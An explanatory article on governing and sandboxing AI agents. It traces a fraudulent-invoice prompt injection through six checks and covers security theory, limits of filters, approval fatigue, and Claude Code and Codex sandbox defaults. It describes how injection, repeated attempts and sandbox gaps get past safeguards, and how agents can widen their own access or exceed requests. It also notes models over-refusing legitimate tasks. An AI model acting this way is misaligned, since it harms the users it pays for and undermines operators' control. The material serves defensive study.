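# Tool governance and sandboxing for AI agents, and the limits of output filtering and self-critique

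## How an AI agent acts, and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is complete. Agents read files, run commands, send messages and spend money for the people and companies that deploy them. Tool governance consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine which actions an agent may take. Sandboxing, one such mechanism, confines a program to certain files, processes and network addresses. Developers also screen what the model writes (output filtering) and have the model review its own work (self-critique). These measures aim to stop harmful actions. After an action has gone through, a separate problem is showing a bank, a supplier or a court whose agent acted, on whose authority, and what exactly it did.

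### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry out each one by hand, and the model has to guess what happened (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

The harness turns the model into an agent. It is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, carries out its requests and applies any checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer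 prompt back. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message and the loop stops.

An agent can start working without anyone at the keyboard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies open-source assistants that start on an incoming message or a timer and then run much the same loop. In all these systems the model only emits text, which the harness may or may not act on, so the model never touches a file or a bank account directly. For this reason, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats isolation, approval gates and permissions as part of harness design.

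Many tools run outside the harness, on other companies' servers. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common standard for agents to discover and call such tools. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines a request for a list of a server's tools. The server replies with each tool's name, description and required argument format. Another request calls a tool by name and supplies its arguments, which for a payment might be an amount, a payee and an account number. The required fields also identify the client software and the protocol version, but none gives the reason for the call.

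The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. That choice affects a lot of software. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the July version, reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main developer kits.

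### Why text in an invoice can work as an instruction

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. An email that appears to come from a regular supplier contains an invoice for $4,800, with new bank details to use from now on. The agent reads the invoice through its email tool and proposes paying the new account. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, includes a similar case, in which hidden text in a legitimate-looking invoice makes a financial assistant replace the vendor's account number with an attacker's.

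The supplier may really have changed banks, as companies sometimes do. An honest invoice and a fraudulent one could match word for word.

If the agent switches accounts because of a line in the invoice, that is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text the agent reads as an instruction. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker is the user typing the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies a document, web page or email that the agent later reads. The invoice attack is indirect, and the attacker needs no access to the company's systems beyond an email address that the agent monitors.

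Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. The fix was a separate channel for control signals, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by marking the text as data, which the database engine will then never execute.

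Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The company's instructions and the supplier's invoice reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf.

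Harnesses label each part of the prompt with a role, such as user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigned to each passage, and found that the passage's style affected this more than its label did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where role confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

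Stronger models resist injection better, but not completely. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. With that many attempts, a single failure is easy to get, so the competition is better evidence that injection remains possible than of how often it works.

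The company could also lose the 4,800 dollars without an injection. If the invoice contains no request, just a false account number, the agent follows the company's instruction to pay invoices and pays the wrong person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks have shifted towards ordinary social engineering like this, and that spotting them becomes as hard as spotting a lie.

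### The payment at six checkpoints

The first chance to stop the payment is self-critique, in which the model reviews its own plan, answer or action before the harness acts. The model can use the company's instructions, the full text of the invoice and any payment history the agent has looked up, and it can consider what the text means. In a bill-paying test that *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reproduces, the bill contained an order to send 50 dollars to another account first, and the model identified the order as a probable injection. Training can strengthen this habit. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that researchers trained to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections then worked on less than half a percent of attempts. Persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10 percent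 of 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were known weak spots.

Self-critique has no source of fact beyond the prompt. Rereading the invoice will not establish whether the supplier changed its bank account, and a passage that misled the model once can mislead it again. Missing facts are a known difficulty for agents' judgement in general. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents office tasks in which permission depended on records outside the request. Across 12 models, the agents avoided the prohibited action in 88.0 percent of the runs where one was possible. In a follow-up with six models, agents took a restricted action in 3.5 percent of runs when the records showed that they had no permission, and in 10.3 percent when the deciding record was missing. Four privacy tasks account for most of that gap. Without them it shrinks to 1.8 percentage points and may be zero,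 so the figures should not be read as a general rate. Still, the changed bank account is a case where the deciding record is missing, since nothing on file confirms or forbids the change.

Even if the model correctly flags the payment as suspicious, the payment can still go ahead unless the review gives a binding verdict, meaning a result the harness must obey.

The next check is an output filter, a pattern matcher or classifier that inspects what the model produces and blocks or alters what it flags as harmful. It might well catch a password in an outgoing email. Here it receives a request to pay 4,800 dollars to a named supplier, which looks like every other payment request that week. A typical filter has neither the invoice nor the supplier's old account number to compare it with. OpenAI reports a similar problem with input filters, which usually miss fully developed attacks because they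 lack the context.

A permission policy is a set of rules, applied by code outside the model, that allow, deny or hold a tool call for approval. The rules can use the tool's name, the arguments, and any company records that a programmer has connected. What the policy stops depends on which rules someone thought to write. A rule that holds payments above 5,000 dollars lets this one through, but a rule that holds any payment to an account not already on the supplier's file would send it to a person for approval. *A2AS* lists human confirmation of bank details among its controls. The policy cannot check whether that person telephones the supplier or just clicks "approve". It also depends on current records. One of Zhao and Lin's tasks concerns an 86,400-dollar payment under a standing limit of 100,000, which a later notice cuts to 50,000. Once the notice takes effect, code that still applies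 the old limit will wrongly let the payment through.

Where the policy sits also affects what it can examine. The July version of MCP copies the tool's name into each request's header, so that a network gateway can allow or refuse calls without reading the rest of the request. A gateway that reads only the name can detect that the agent is making a payment, but not the recipient or the amount.

The sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, often with an egress allowlist, a list of the only outside addresses the program may contact. If the agent tried to open payroll files or upload the customer database to an unknown server, a good sandbox would prevent it. But it would allow the payment, whichever account receives the money, because the connection is to the company's own bank, whose address must be on the list for the agent to do its job. The payment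 may not even pass through the sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the tool Codex supplies for running commands, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

The payment request reaches the bank with a credential, a proof of identity or authority that another system can verify, such as a key or a signed certificate. The bank checks that the credential is genuine and covers a payment of this size, but it does not have the invoice. If the company uses one key for all its payments, the bank also cannot tell whether a clerk or an agent made the request. Stronger signatures alone do not make up for this missing information. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, found that an agent misled before signing can produce an authorisation that is cryptographically valid but contrary to what the user intended.

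The log is the last of the six checks, and it doesn't block any actions. It can hold more than any other check examines, because the harness can record the whole prompt, every tool call and result, and the name of whoever approved the payment. David C advises keeping roughly that much. But a log is only useful as an audit trail if nobody has altered it, and Pirch and colleagues found that most agents of the kind they studied write to a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The company also owns the log and chooses what goes in it, and the bank and the supplier have no copy.

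### Judgement, enforcement and answering for an action

Of these checks, self-critique and classifier-based output filters depend on a model's judgement, while a spending cap, an egress allowlist and the bank's test of a key run as ordinary code. The code gives the same result however persuasive the invoice is. A sentence in the prompt telling the model never to pay a new account also depends on the model's judgement. Pirch and colleagues stress that such guidance works only through the model, so later text can override it.

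David C and OpenAI both rely mainly on code. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom some customers will inevitably deceive, so the company caps the worker's refunds in software. This is convincing where code can measure the harm, as it can with the size of a refund, but less so for the invoice. A rule that blocks every changed account also blocks the honest supplier who moved banks, so somebody has to judge which case it is. Caution in the model also hinders legitimate work. The two models with the best safety scores in Zhao and Lin's tests left about 12 and 16 percent of legitimate tasks unfinished.

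Preventing an action and establishing who was responsible for it afterwards require different controls. Suppose the payment goes through, and three weeks later the real supplier asks for its money. The bank can show that someone used a valid company key, but not whether the accounts agent used it or who had given the agent that authority. The company can produce its log, but the supplier has to take it on trust. A tighter sandbox or a stricter filter might have stopped the payment, but neither would give the supplier or the bank anything to verify. They would need good records, which would help them settle who owes the 4,800 dollars but would not have prevented the payment.

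Several kinds of evidence bear on these checks. Formal arguments can prove that a check must hold or must fail under stated assumptions, but they do not give a failure rate in practice. Surveys record which controls developers have built, but this does not show that the controls work. Controlled experiments measure rates for the attacks and tasks that the experimenters chose, mainly the attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the attacker achieves the goal) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags). Incidents test controls under real conditions, but only those that somebody noticed and disclosed can be studied. Standards, laws and prototypes for credentials and records indicate what an outsider could verify in principle, which may be well ahead of anything in use.

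## What theory says filters, self-checks and enforced limits can do

The theory of enforced limits is about fifty years older than AI agents, and much of it applies to them with little change. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that a user with a legitimate account might write programs to reach other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do, and refuses any attempt the list doesn't allow.

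An accounts agent that has read a fraudulent invoice resembles the Air Force's malicious user because it has legitimate access and may be carrying out an outsider's wishes. Pirch and colleagues make the same comparison, treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else.

### The reference monitor

Anderson's monitor must run on every access, and no program may be able to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can establish that it works. He measured a commercial Honeywell system against these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while doing work on a program's behalf. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor still failed the size requirement,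 because nobody could verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson also rejected attack exercises as a substitute for verification, because they can prove that a system has a flaw but not that it is secure.

For the accounts agent, running on every access means that every payment must go through the permission policy before it reaches the bank. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a checking program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and meets all of Anderson's requirements, but only in a deployment with no other path to the tools. An agent that can also run shell commands may well have another path. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor lower down, where all input and output leave the agent's environment, because a monitor at the tool-call layer covers only the actions that the agent declares. But activity at the lower level is harder to interpret. A payment call includes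 a payee and an amount, while a shell command may not show what it will do. *Tether* (2026) has to infer actions such as copying or uploading a file from the requests that a running command makes to the operating system.

Resistance to tampering is often missing in practice. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested run their file access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code has the same privileges as the checks.

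A spending cap meets the size requirement because a programmer can read every line of it, but nobody can test a language model on all the texts it might receive. By Anderson's standard, a classifier-based filter or a model's review of its own work therefore cannot serve as a reference monitor, even where the harness enforces the verdict. Verified code has limits too. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, but acknowledges that a compromised directory can still give it a wrong address. If the fraudster first persuades a clerk to change the supplier's file, a proven monitor will allow the payment.

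### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

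Hardy argued that the compiler went wrong because it held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one applied to which file. David C's description of language models as confusable deputies draws on this case. In the accounts example, the invoice supplies the account number and the company supplies the authority to pay. The bank checks only the authority, which is genuine.

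Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would have needed to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. A payment tool could work the same way, accepting a token for a supplier's record instead of an account number, with only the purchasing department able to create tokens. The tool would then not accept the account number in the invoice.

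That would stop the 4,800-dollar payment. But when a supplier really does change banks, somebody has to issue a new token, and the fraudster will write to that person instead. An agent that holds tokens for fifty suppliers can also still pick the wrong one after reading a misleading email. Capabilities are therefore a more complete answer for compilers like Hardy's, which never misread its instructions, than for language models.

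### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how to run an arbitrary program on confidential data so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. He sorted the possible leaks into storage that others can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the program's services, and covert channels, which are side effects that nobody intended for communication. Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but he judged this impractical because it would also block routine requests to the operating system.

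Total isolation would not suit the accounts agent either, because it has to reach the bank, and the payee can read the details in a payment. Lampson estimated that a restricted format could cut what a bill leaks to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating the leak would take far more drastic measures. An egress allowlist likewise limits leakage but doesn't stop it.

Lampson also noticed that a customer whose program returns wrong results can show them to somebody, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The real supplier will eventually ask for its 4,800 dollars, whereas nobody will report that the payroll file has reached a stranger.

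### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, for every forbidden run of the program there must be some step *i* such that every possible run with the same first *i* steps is also forbidden. A violation therefore shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

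A monitor can enforce a ban on paying accounts outside the supplier's file, because the violation is complete at the moment of payment. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which needs a monitor with only two states, before and after the reading. The capability monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) can similarly withdraw tools from an agent once it has read untrusted text. A blunt version of this rule would be useless for the accounts agent, whose job is to read suppliers' invoices and then pay them.

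Some reasonable-sounding rules are not safety properties. For example, no finite run can violate a guarantee that a paying customer will receive the service, because the seller could still deliver later. A ban on information flow is not a safety property either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the ban, but this also stops some harmless work.

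Schneider's theorem also assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot corrupt the monitor, and that the rule covers every relevant action. If a rule about sending messages omits one way to send them, a monitor that enforces the rule correctly will still let messages out that way.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the analysis to agents that call tools, using an email and payments assistant as the example. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient is enforceable because the check only has to add up amounts. A rule that nothing more goes out after the user revokes access is also enforceable. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder, because something has to judge whether a message contains personal data. Ray's guarantee holds only if that judgement is correct.

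Such rules need a record of earlier calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a planted instruction can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. A 5,000-dollar limit on single payments would allow three payments of 4,800 dollars to one account in a day, while a daily cap of 10,000 dollars per recipient would stop the third. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also lets rules refer to which message led to an action and which approvals came before it. A company could then hold any payment whose account number came from an email.

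Ray proves that a monitor that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, but one that can hold the payment and release it later can. *Kairos* is built around this option. A company could use it to hold the 4,800 dollars until a clerk has phoned the supplier on the old number. If the payment is refused, the monitor has to report that to the agent, or the agent will carry on as though the supplier had been paid.

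### Why no filter can judge meaning perfectly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an output is permitted. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, so a filter can enforce it exactly. If the policy is undecidable, every filter errs on infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The same limit applies to a filter that is itself a language model.

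*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can settle, for all programs, any nontrivial question about what they compute. No filter can therefore be right about every piece of code a model might write. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends related results to the operations a program performs as it runs. The proofs concern idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers.

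Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow any instruction for rewriting its output, and that nobody can tell the filter what the recipient can recover from the rewritten text. Under these assumptions, a filter that judges meaning from the output alone must permit everything or nothing. The assumption about the recipient is plausible for emails to strangers. It is much less plausible for a payment request, because the recipient is the bank's software, which reads a fixed set of fields in one known way.

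Glukhov and colleagues also show that a filter can judge each text correctly and still fail, because someone can collect harmless pieces in separate sessions and combine them into a whole that the filter would have blocked. This only works for a person who knows how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger, though the paper adds that a tool such as an email service might do the combining. It recommends treating this as a computer security problem and controlling which users and inputs can reach which tools and data.

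The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. Under these assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The paper's theorem on output filters shows that, for some models and some standards of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

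These theorems state that bad cases exist, but they do not show that any model in use is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may look contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses often become real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker used one in Ethereum contracts to steal more than 60 million dollars. This is a good reason not to promise a filter that works for every model, but it gives no basis for estimating how often a filter on an accounts agent will fail. The paper's conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety is too strong to apply to any particular deployment.

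The theorem about prompts does not apply to self-critique, because a model that reviews its own work has as much computing power as the model under review. But then someone has to establish that the reviewer is trustworthy, which was the original problem. Ray adds that any reviewer making a single decision on fixed information faces a best achievable trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, which no combination of judges using the same information can beat. Rereading the invoice may bring a model closer to that limit, but changing the limit requires new information, such as from a call to the supplier.

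### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

The impossibility results describe worst cases, and a filter may still do well on the traffic it receives. Amer and colleagues say that their theorem sets no minimum on average error. For any fixed pattern of traffic, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. But no general procedure finds these filters. Real outputs also have a maximum length, and for any given length an exact filter exists in principle.

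A low average error does not limit the damage from an attacker, however, because the attacker chooses which outputs the filter receives.

For the accounts agent, it is more useful to avoid judging meaning wherever possible. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. For example, checking whether the account number in a payment call matches the number on file only requires comparing two strings. But when the agent writes an email, the possible harm is in the text, so the filter has to judge what the text means.

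### Error rates at volume

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and one of them is harmful. A filter that detects 95 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will flag, on average, 0.95 harmful calls and 99.99 harmless ones a day. Its precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, is 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99), or about 0.94 percent. A clerk who spends five minutes on each alert needs more than eight hours to review a day's alerts, and nearly all of that time goes to harmless calls.

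Better detection hardly improves precision, which is still only 0.99 percent when detection is perfect. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that approves every call is right 99.99 percent of the time.

A rule on structured arguments can reduce the number of calls the filter has to check. Suppose 20 of the day's calls are payments to accounts not on file, including the harmful one. If the same filter runs only on those 20, it raises about 0.19 false alarms a day, and precision rises to 83 percent. Twenty is also few enough that the company could hold them all and phone the suppliers.

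Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past a filter. If the filter misses 5 percent of attacks and the attacker makes 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Ray gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − β)^H, for a miss rate β and H tries. To keep that chance below 5 percent over 50 tries, the filter could miss only about one attack in 1,000.

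This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. A filter that always gives the same answer to the same text will miss all of fifty copies of one invoice or none of them, so the chance of a miss stays at 5 percent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Blocking can also change what the agent does next. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a strict judge, the judge prevented 34 attacks from succeeding, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present.

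A second check reduces missed attacks only if it catches some that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 5 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Over 50 independent tries, that cuts the chance of at least one miss from 92 percent to about 12 percent, provided the harness blocks whatever either check flags. If both checks miss the same attacks, the joint miss rate stays at 5 percent and the second check adds only false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless calls, independently of the other, the two together would flag about 199 harmless calls a day.

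In the case of the changed bank account, the checks probably share a blind spot. An output filter and a self-critique step may use different models, but neither has the record that would show whether the change is genuine, so a well-written invoice can get past both. A clerk who phones the supplier can also make mistakes, but is unlikely to be fooled by the same invoice.

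## Surveys of how agents' execution environments are constrained

A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Developers can confine an agent by controlling how much of the kernel its commands can reach, which files and network addresses it can use, and which actions need permission. Most of these techniques are older than language models. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run the coding agent Claude Code, compares several of them by strength, speed and difficulty of setup.

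### Separating the agent from the computer

A virtual machine gives the strongest separation. It is a simulated computer that runs on a real one (the host) and has its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over this kernel can reach the host only through a further flaw, either in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the simulated disks and network cards. A microVM leaves out most of the simulated devices, so there is less code to attack and load. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic.

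Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the drawbacks of using a virtual machine to contain Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product did not work at all when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the machine, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards instead of watching live. The machine protects only what stays outside it, and a misbehaving agent can still damage files in the folder that the user chooses to make available inside.

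A user-space kernel gives some of the same protection without a full virtual machine. The best-known example, gVisor, is an ordinary program that sits between the agent's code and the host's kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to break gVisor first, and even then has only limited access to the host's kernel. The slowdown depends on the work. Anthropic puts it at almost nothing for pure calculation, about twofold for simple system calls, and 10 to 200 times in the worst cases for programs that constantly open and close files. A coding agent that searches thousands of source files would slow down much more than an accounts agent that makes a few payments.

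Linux namespaces give a container a separate view of files, processes and the network, and control groups (cgroups) cap its memory, its processor time and the number of processes it can start. Containers start quickly and run at nearly full speed, but they share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let code escape. Flaws in the software that starts containers can also expose the host. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of research on confining agents, cites a 2024 flaw in one such program, runc, which many agent sandboxes depend on. The flaw, since fixed by runc's developers, let a specially built container reach the host's files. A container's strength also depends on its configuration. Anthropic's example of a hardened container needs more than a dozen options, and leaving out the one that disables the network would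 let code inside send data out.

Developers can also restrict individual system calls. Linux's seccomp feature checks each call against a filter, and Docker, the most common container software, blocks about 44 kinds of call by default. Seccomp can filter by the kind of call but not by the file it names. Landlock, another Linux feature, controls file access by letting a program restrict itself and everything it starts to certain directories. Apple computers have a similar feature called Seatbelt. These restrictions slow programs very little, but the agent still shares the host's kernel, and some legitimate software stops working. For example, Docker does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox.

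### Files, network addresses and keys

A perfectly isolated agent would have nothing to work on, so someone has to decide what it can access. An agent that only analyses code can have read-only access to it. But even read-only access is risky, because project folders often contain passwords and access keys. Anthropic lists ten groups of files to remove or clean before granting it. If an agent can also edit the settings that its own harness loads, it can give itself more access the next time the harness starts. Claude Code's sandbox and Codex's both block changes to these settings files, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write.

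An egress allowlist usually depends on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network traffic and refuses any host not on the list. The sandbox has no other route out, so software that does not use the proxy cannot connect even to an allowed host. Anthropic says this affects most database programs in Claude Code's sandbox. Claude Code's default proxy also checks only the host name that a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. A proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic is stricter, but the operator has to install and maintain an extra certificate.

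An allowed host may also offer more functions than the operator intended. After data left through one of its own permitted addresses, Anthropic concluded that allowing a host amounts to granting every function the host offers. By the same reasoning, an accounts agent with access to the bank's address can use every payment function its key covers.

The key can stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without a key, or with a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real one after checking the destination. An attacker cannot make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never has it. But the agent can still use the key through the proxy, which would add it to the fraudulent 4,800-dollar payment as it would to a legitimate one.

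### Approvals and approval fatigue

All of these limits apply with or without human supervision. In approval modes, the harness also asks a person before taking certain actions. Both Claude Code and Codex let the user choose how often this happens, from nearly every command to almost never. Approval can catch a fraudulent action that a sandbox allows, but only if the person reads the request.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. The 93 percent figure does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that people approve, which Anthropic does not report. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new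 users but also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them had moved from reviewing each action to stepping in when the agent went wrong. That only works for people who can tell when it is going wrong. An office worker who cannot read shell commands has little basis for approving one, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary.

A sandbox can reduce the fatigue of approving prompts. Running commands in one cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, because it no longer had to ask about most commands. This works well for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox, such as editing a project file. A payment has effects outside it, so a company that wants a clerk to review payments still has to ask for approval, preferably for only a few of them.

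Both companies also offer a model that answers permission requests in the user's place. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. In Codex's similar feature, Auto-review, a separate agent grades requests to act outside the sandbox based on the user's intent and the likely effect. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. OpenAI argues that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page. Using a model avoids the fatigue of human reviewers, but a miss rate of 17 percent is far too high for it to be the only check on a serious action. Anthropic presents auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for it.

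### Rules, expiring permissions and undo

A permission policy can settle many requests in advance. OpenAI, for instance, describes how Codex users can write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands based on their opening words. These rules take almost no computation to check, but they work less well for shell commands than for payment calls, because many different commands can have the same effect. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands that found gaps in 69.0 to 98.6 percent of them, depending on the kind of gap. A sandbox avoids this weakness because the operating system limits what the running command can do, however it is worded.

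Rules and sandboxes can also interact unexpectedly. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, a rule that approves the command in advance also approves the rerun. A developer who wrote the rule to avoid prompts has therefore also allowed the command to run outside the sandbox. Administrators can disable these reruns.

Permissions tend to outlast the task that needed them. PORTICO, a research system that Rashidi describes, gives a coding agent tokens for each subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. Similarly, in Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier can approve a list of network hosts for a single command, and the permission ends when the command does. But a user who answers an ordinary prompt with "don't ask again" allows access to that host in later sessions too. Expiry gives an attacker less time to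 exploit a permission, but it leads to more requests, and somebody has to define where each task ends. It would not have stopped the invoice fraud, because the agent made that payment while its permission was still valid.

Another approach is to let the agent act, then undo any damage using snapshots and rollback. DeltaBox, another research system in Rashidi's survey, saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot, so it can save or restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds. A simpler option is an overlay file system, which puts the agent's changes in a separate layer that a person can inspect and then apply or discard. The designers of YoloFS, a file system of this general kind, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users typically had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and answering constant approval requests.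 Reviewing the changes once at the end avoids both problems.

Undo also does not require anyone to predict the mistake. But it works only on things the system controls, so restoring yesterday's files does not unsend an email or recover 4,800 dollars.

### What the products switch on

On a developer's own computer, Claude Code and Codex use nearly the same techniques but have different default settings. The defaults below come from Anthropic's sandbox documentation and *Choose a sandbox environment*, and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

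| Product | Sandbox at the start | Network at the start | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, own computer | Off | Permission prompts | Commands can read key files unless the user blocks them |
| Codex, own computer | On, with writing only in the workspace | Off | The user can make chosen files unreadable |
| Claude Code, cloud session | On, in Anthropic's virtual machine | Default allowlist | The user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox |
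| Codex, cloud | On, in OpenAI's container | Off while the agent works | OpenAI removes the environment's secrets before the agent starts |

Codex is stricter than Claude Code by default. Even when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Bolin noted a similar gap in Codex.

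Claude Code can also run commands without a sandbox when the user has not chosen to. This happens if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux subsystem, unless an administrator has set Claude Code to exit instead. Anthropic warns that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for an agent that works unattended, and recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine, or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic publishes. The customer has to set this up, except in Anthropic's own cloud sessions. A company can require the shell sandbox for all its developers through Claude Code itself, but needs other management software to require containers or virtual machines.

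Codex users can also loosen its defaults, and one option turns off both the sandbox and the approvals, though a company can forbid this. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the rules for OpenAI's own staff, who must keep the sandbox on and need approval to reach unfamiliar domains.

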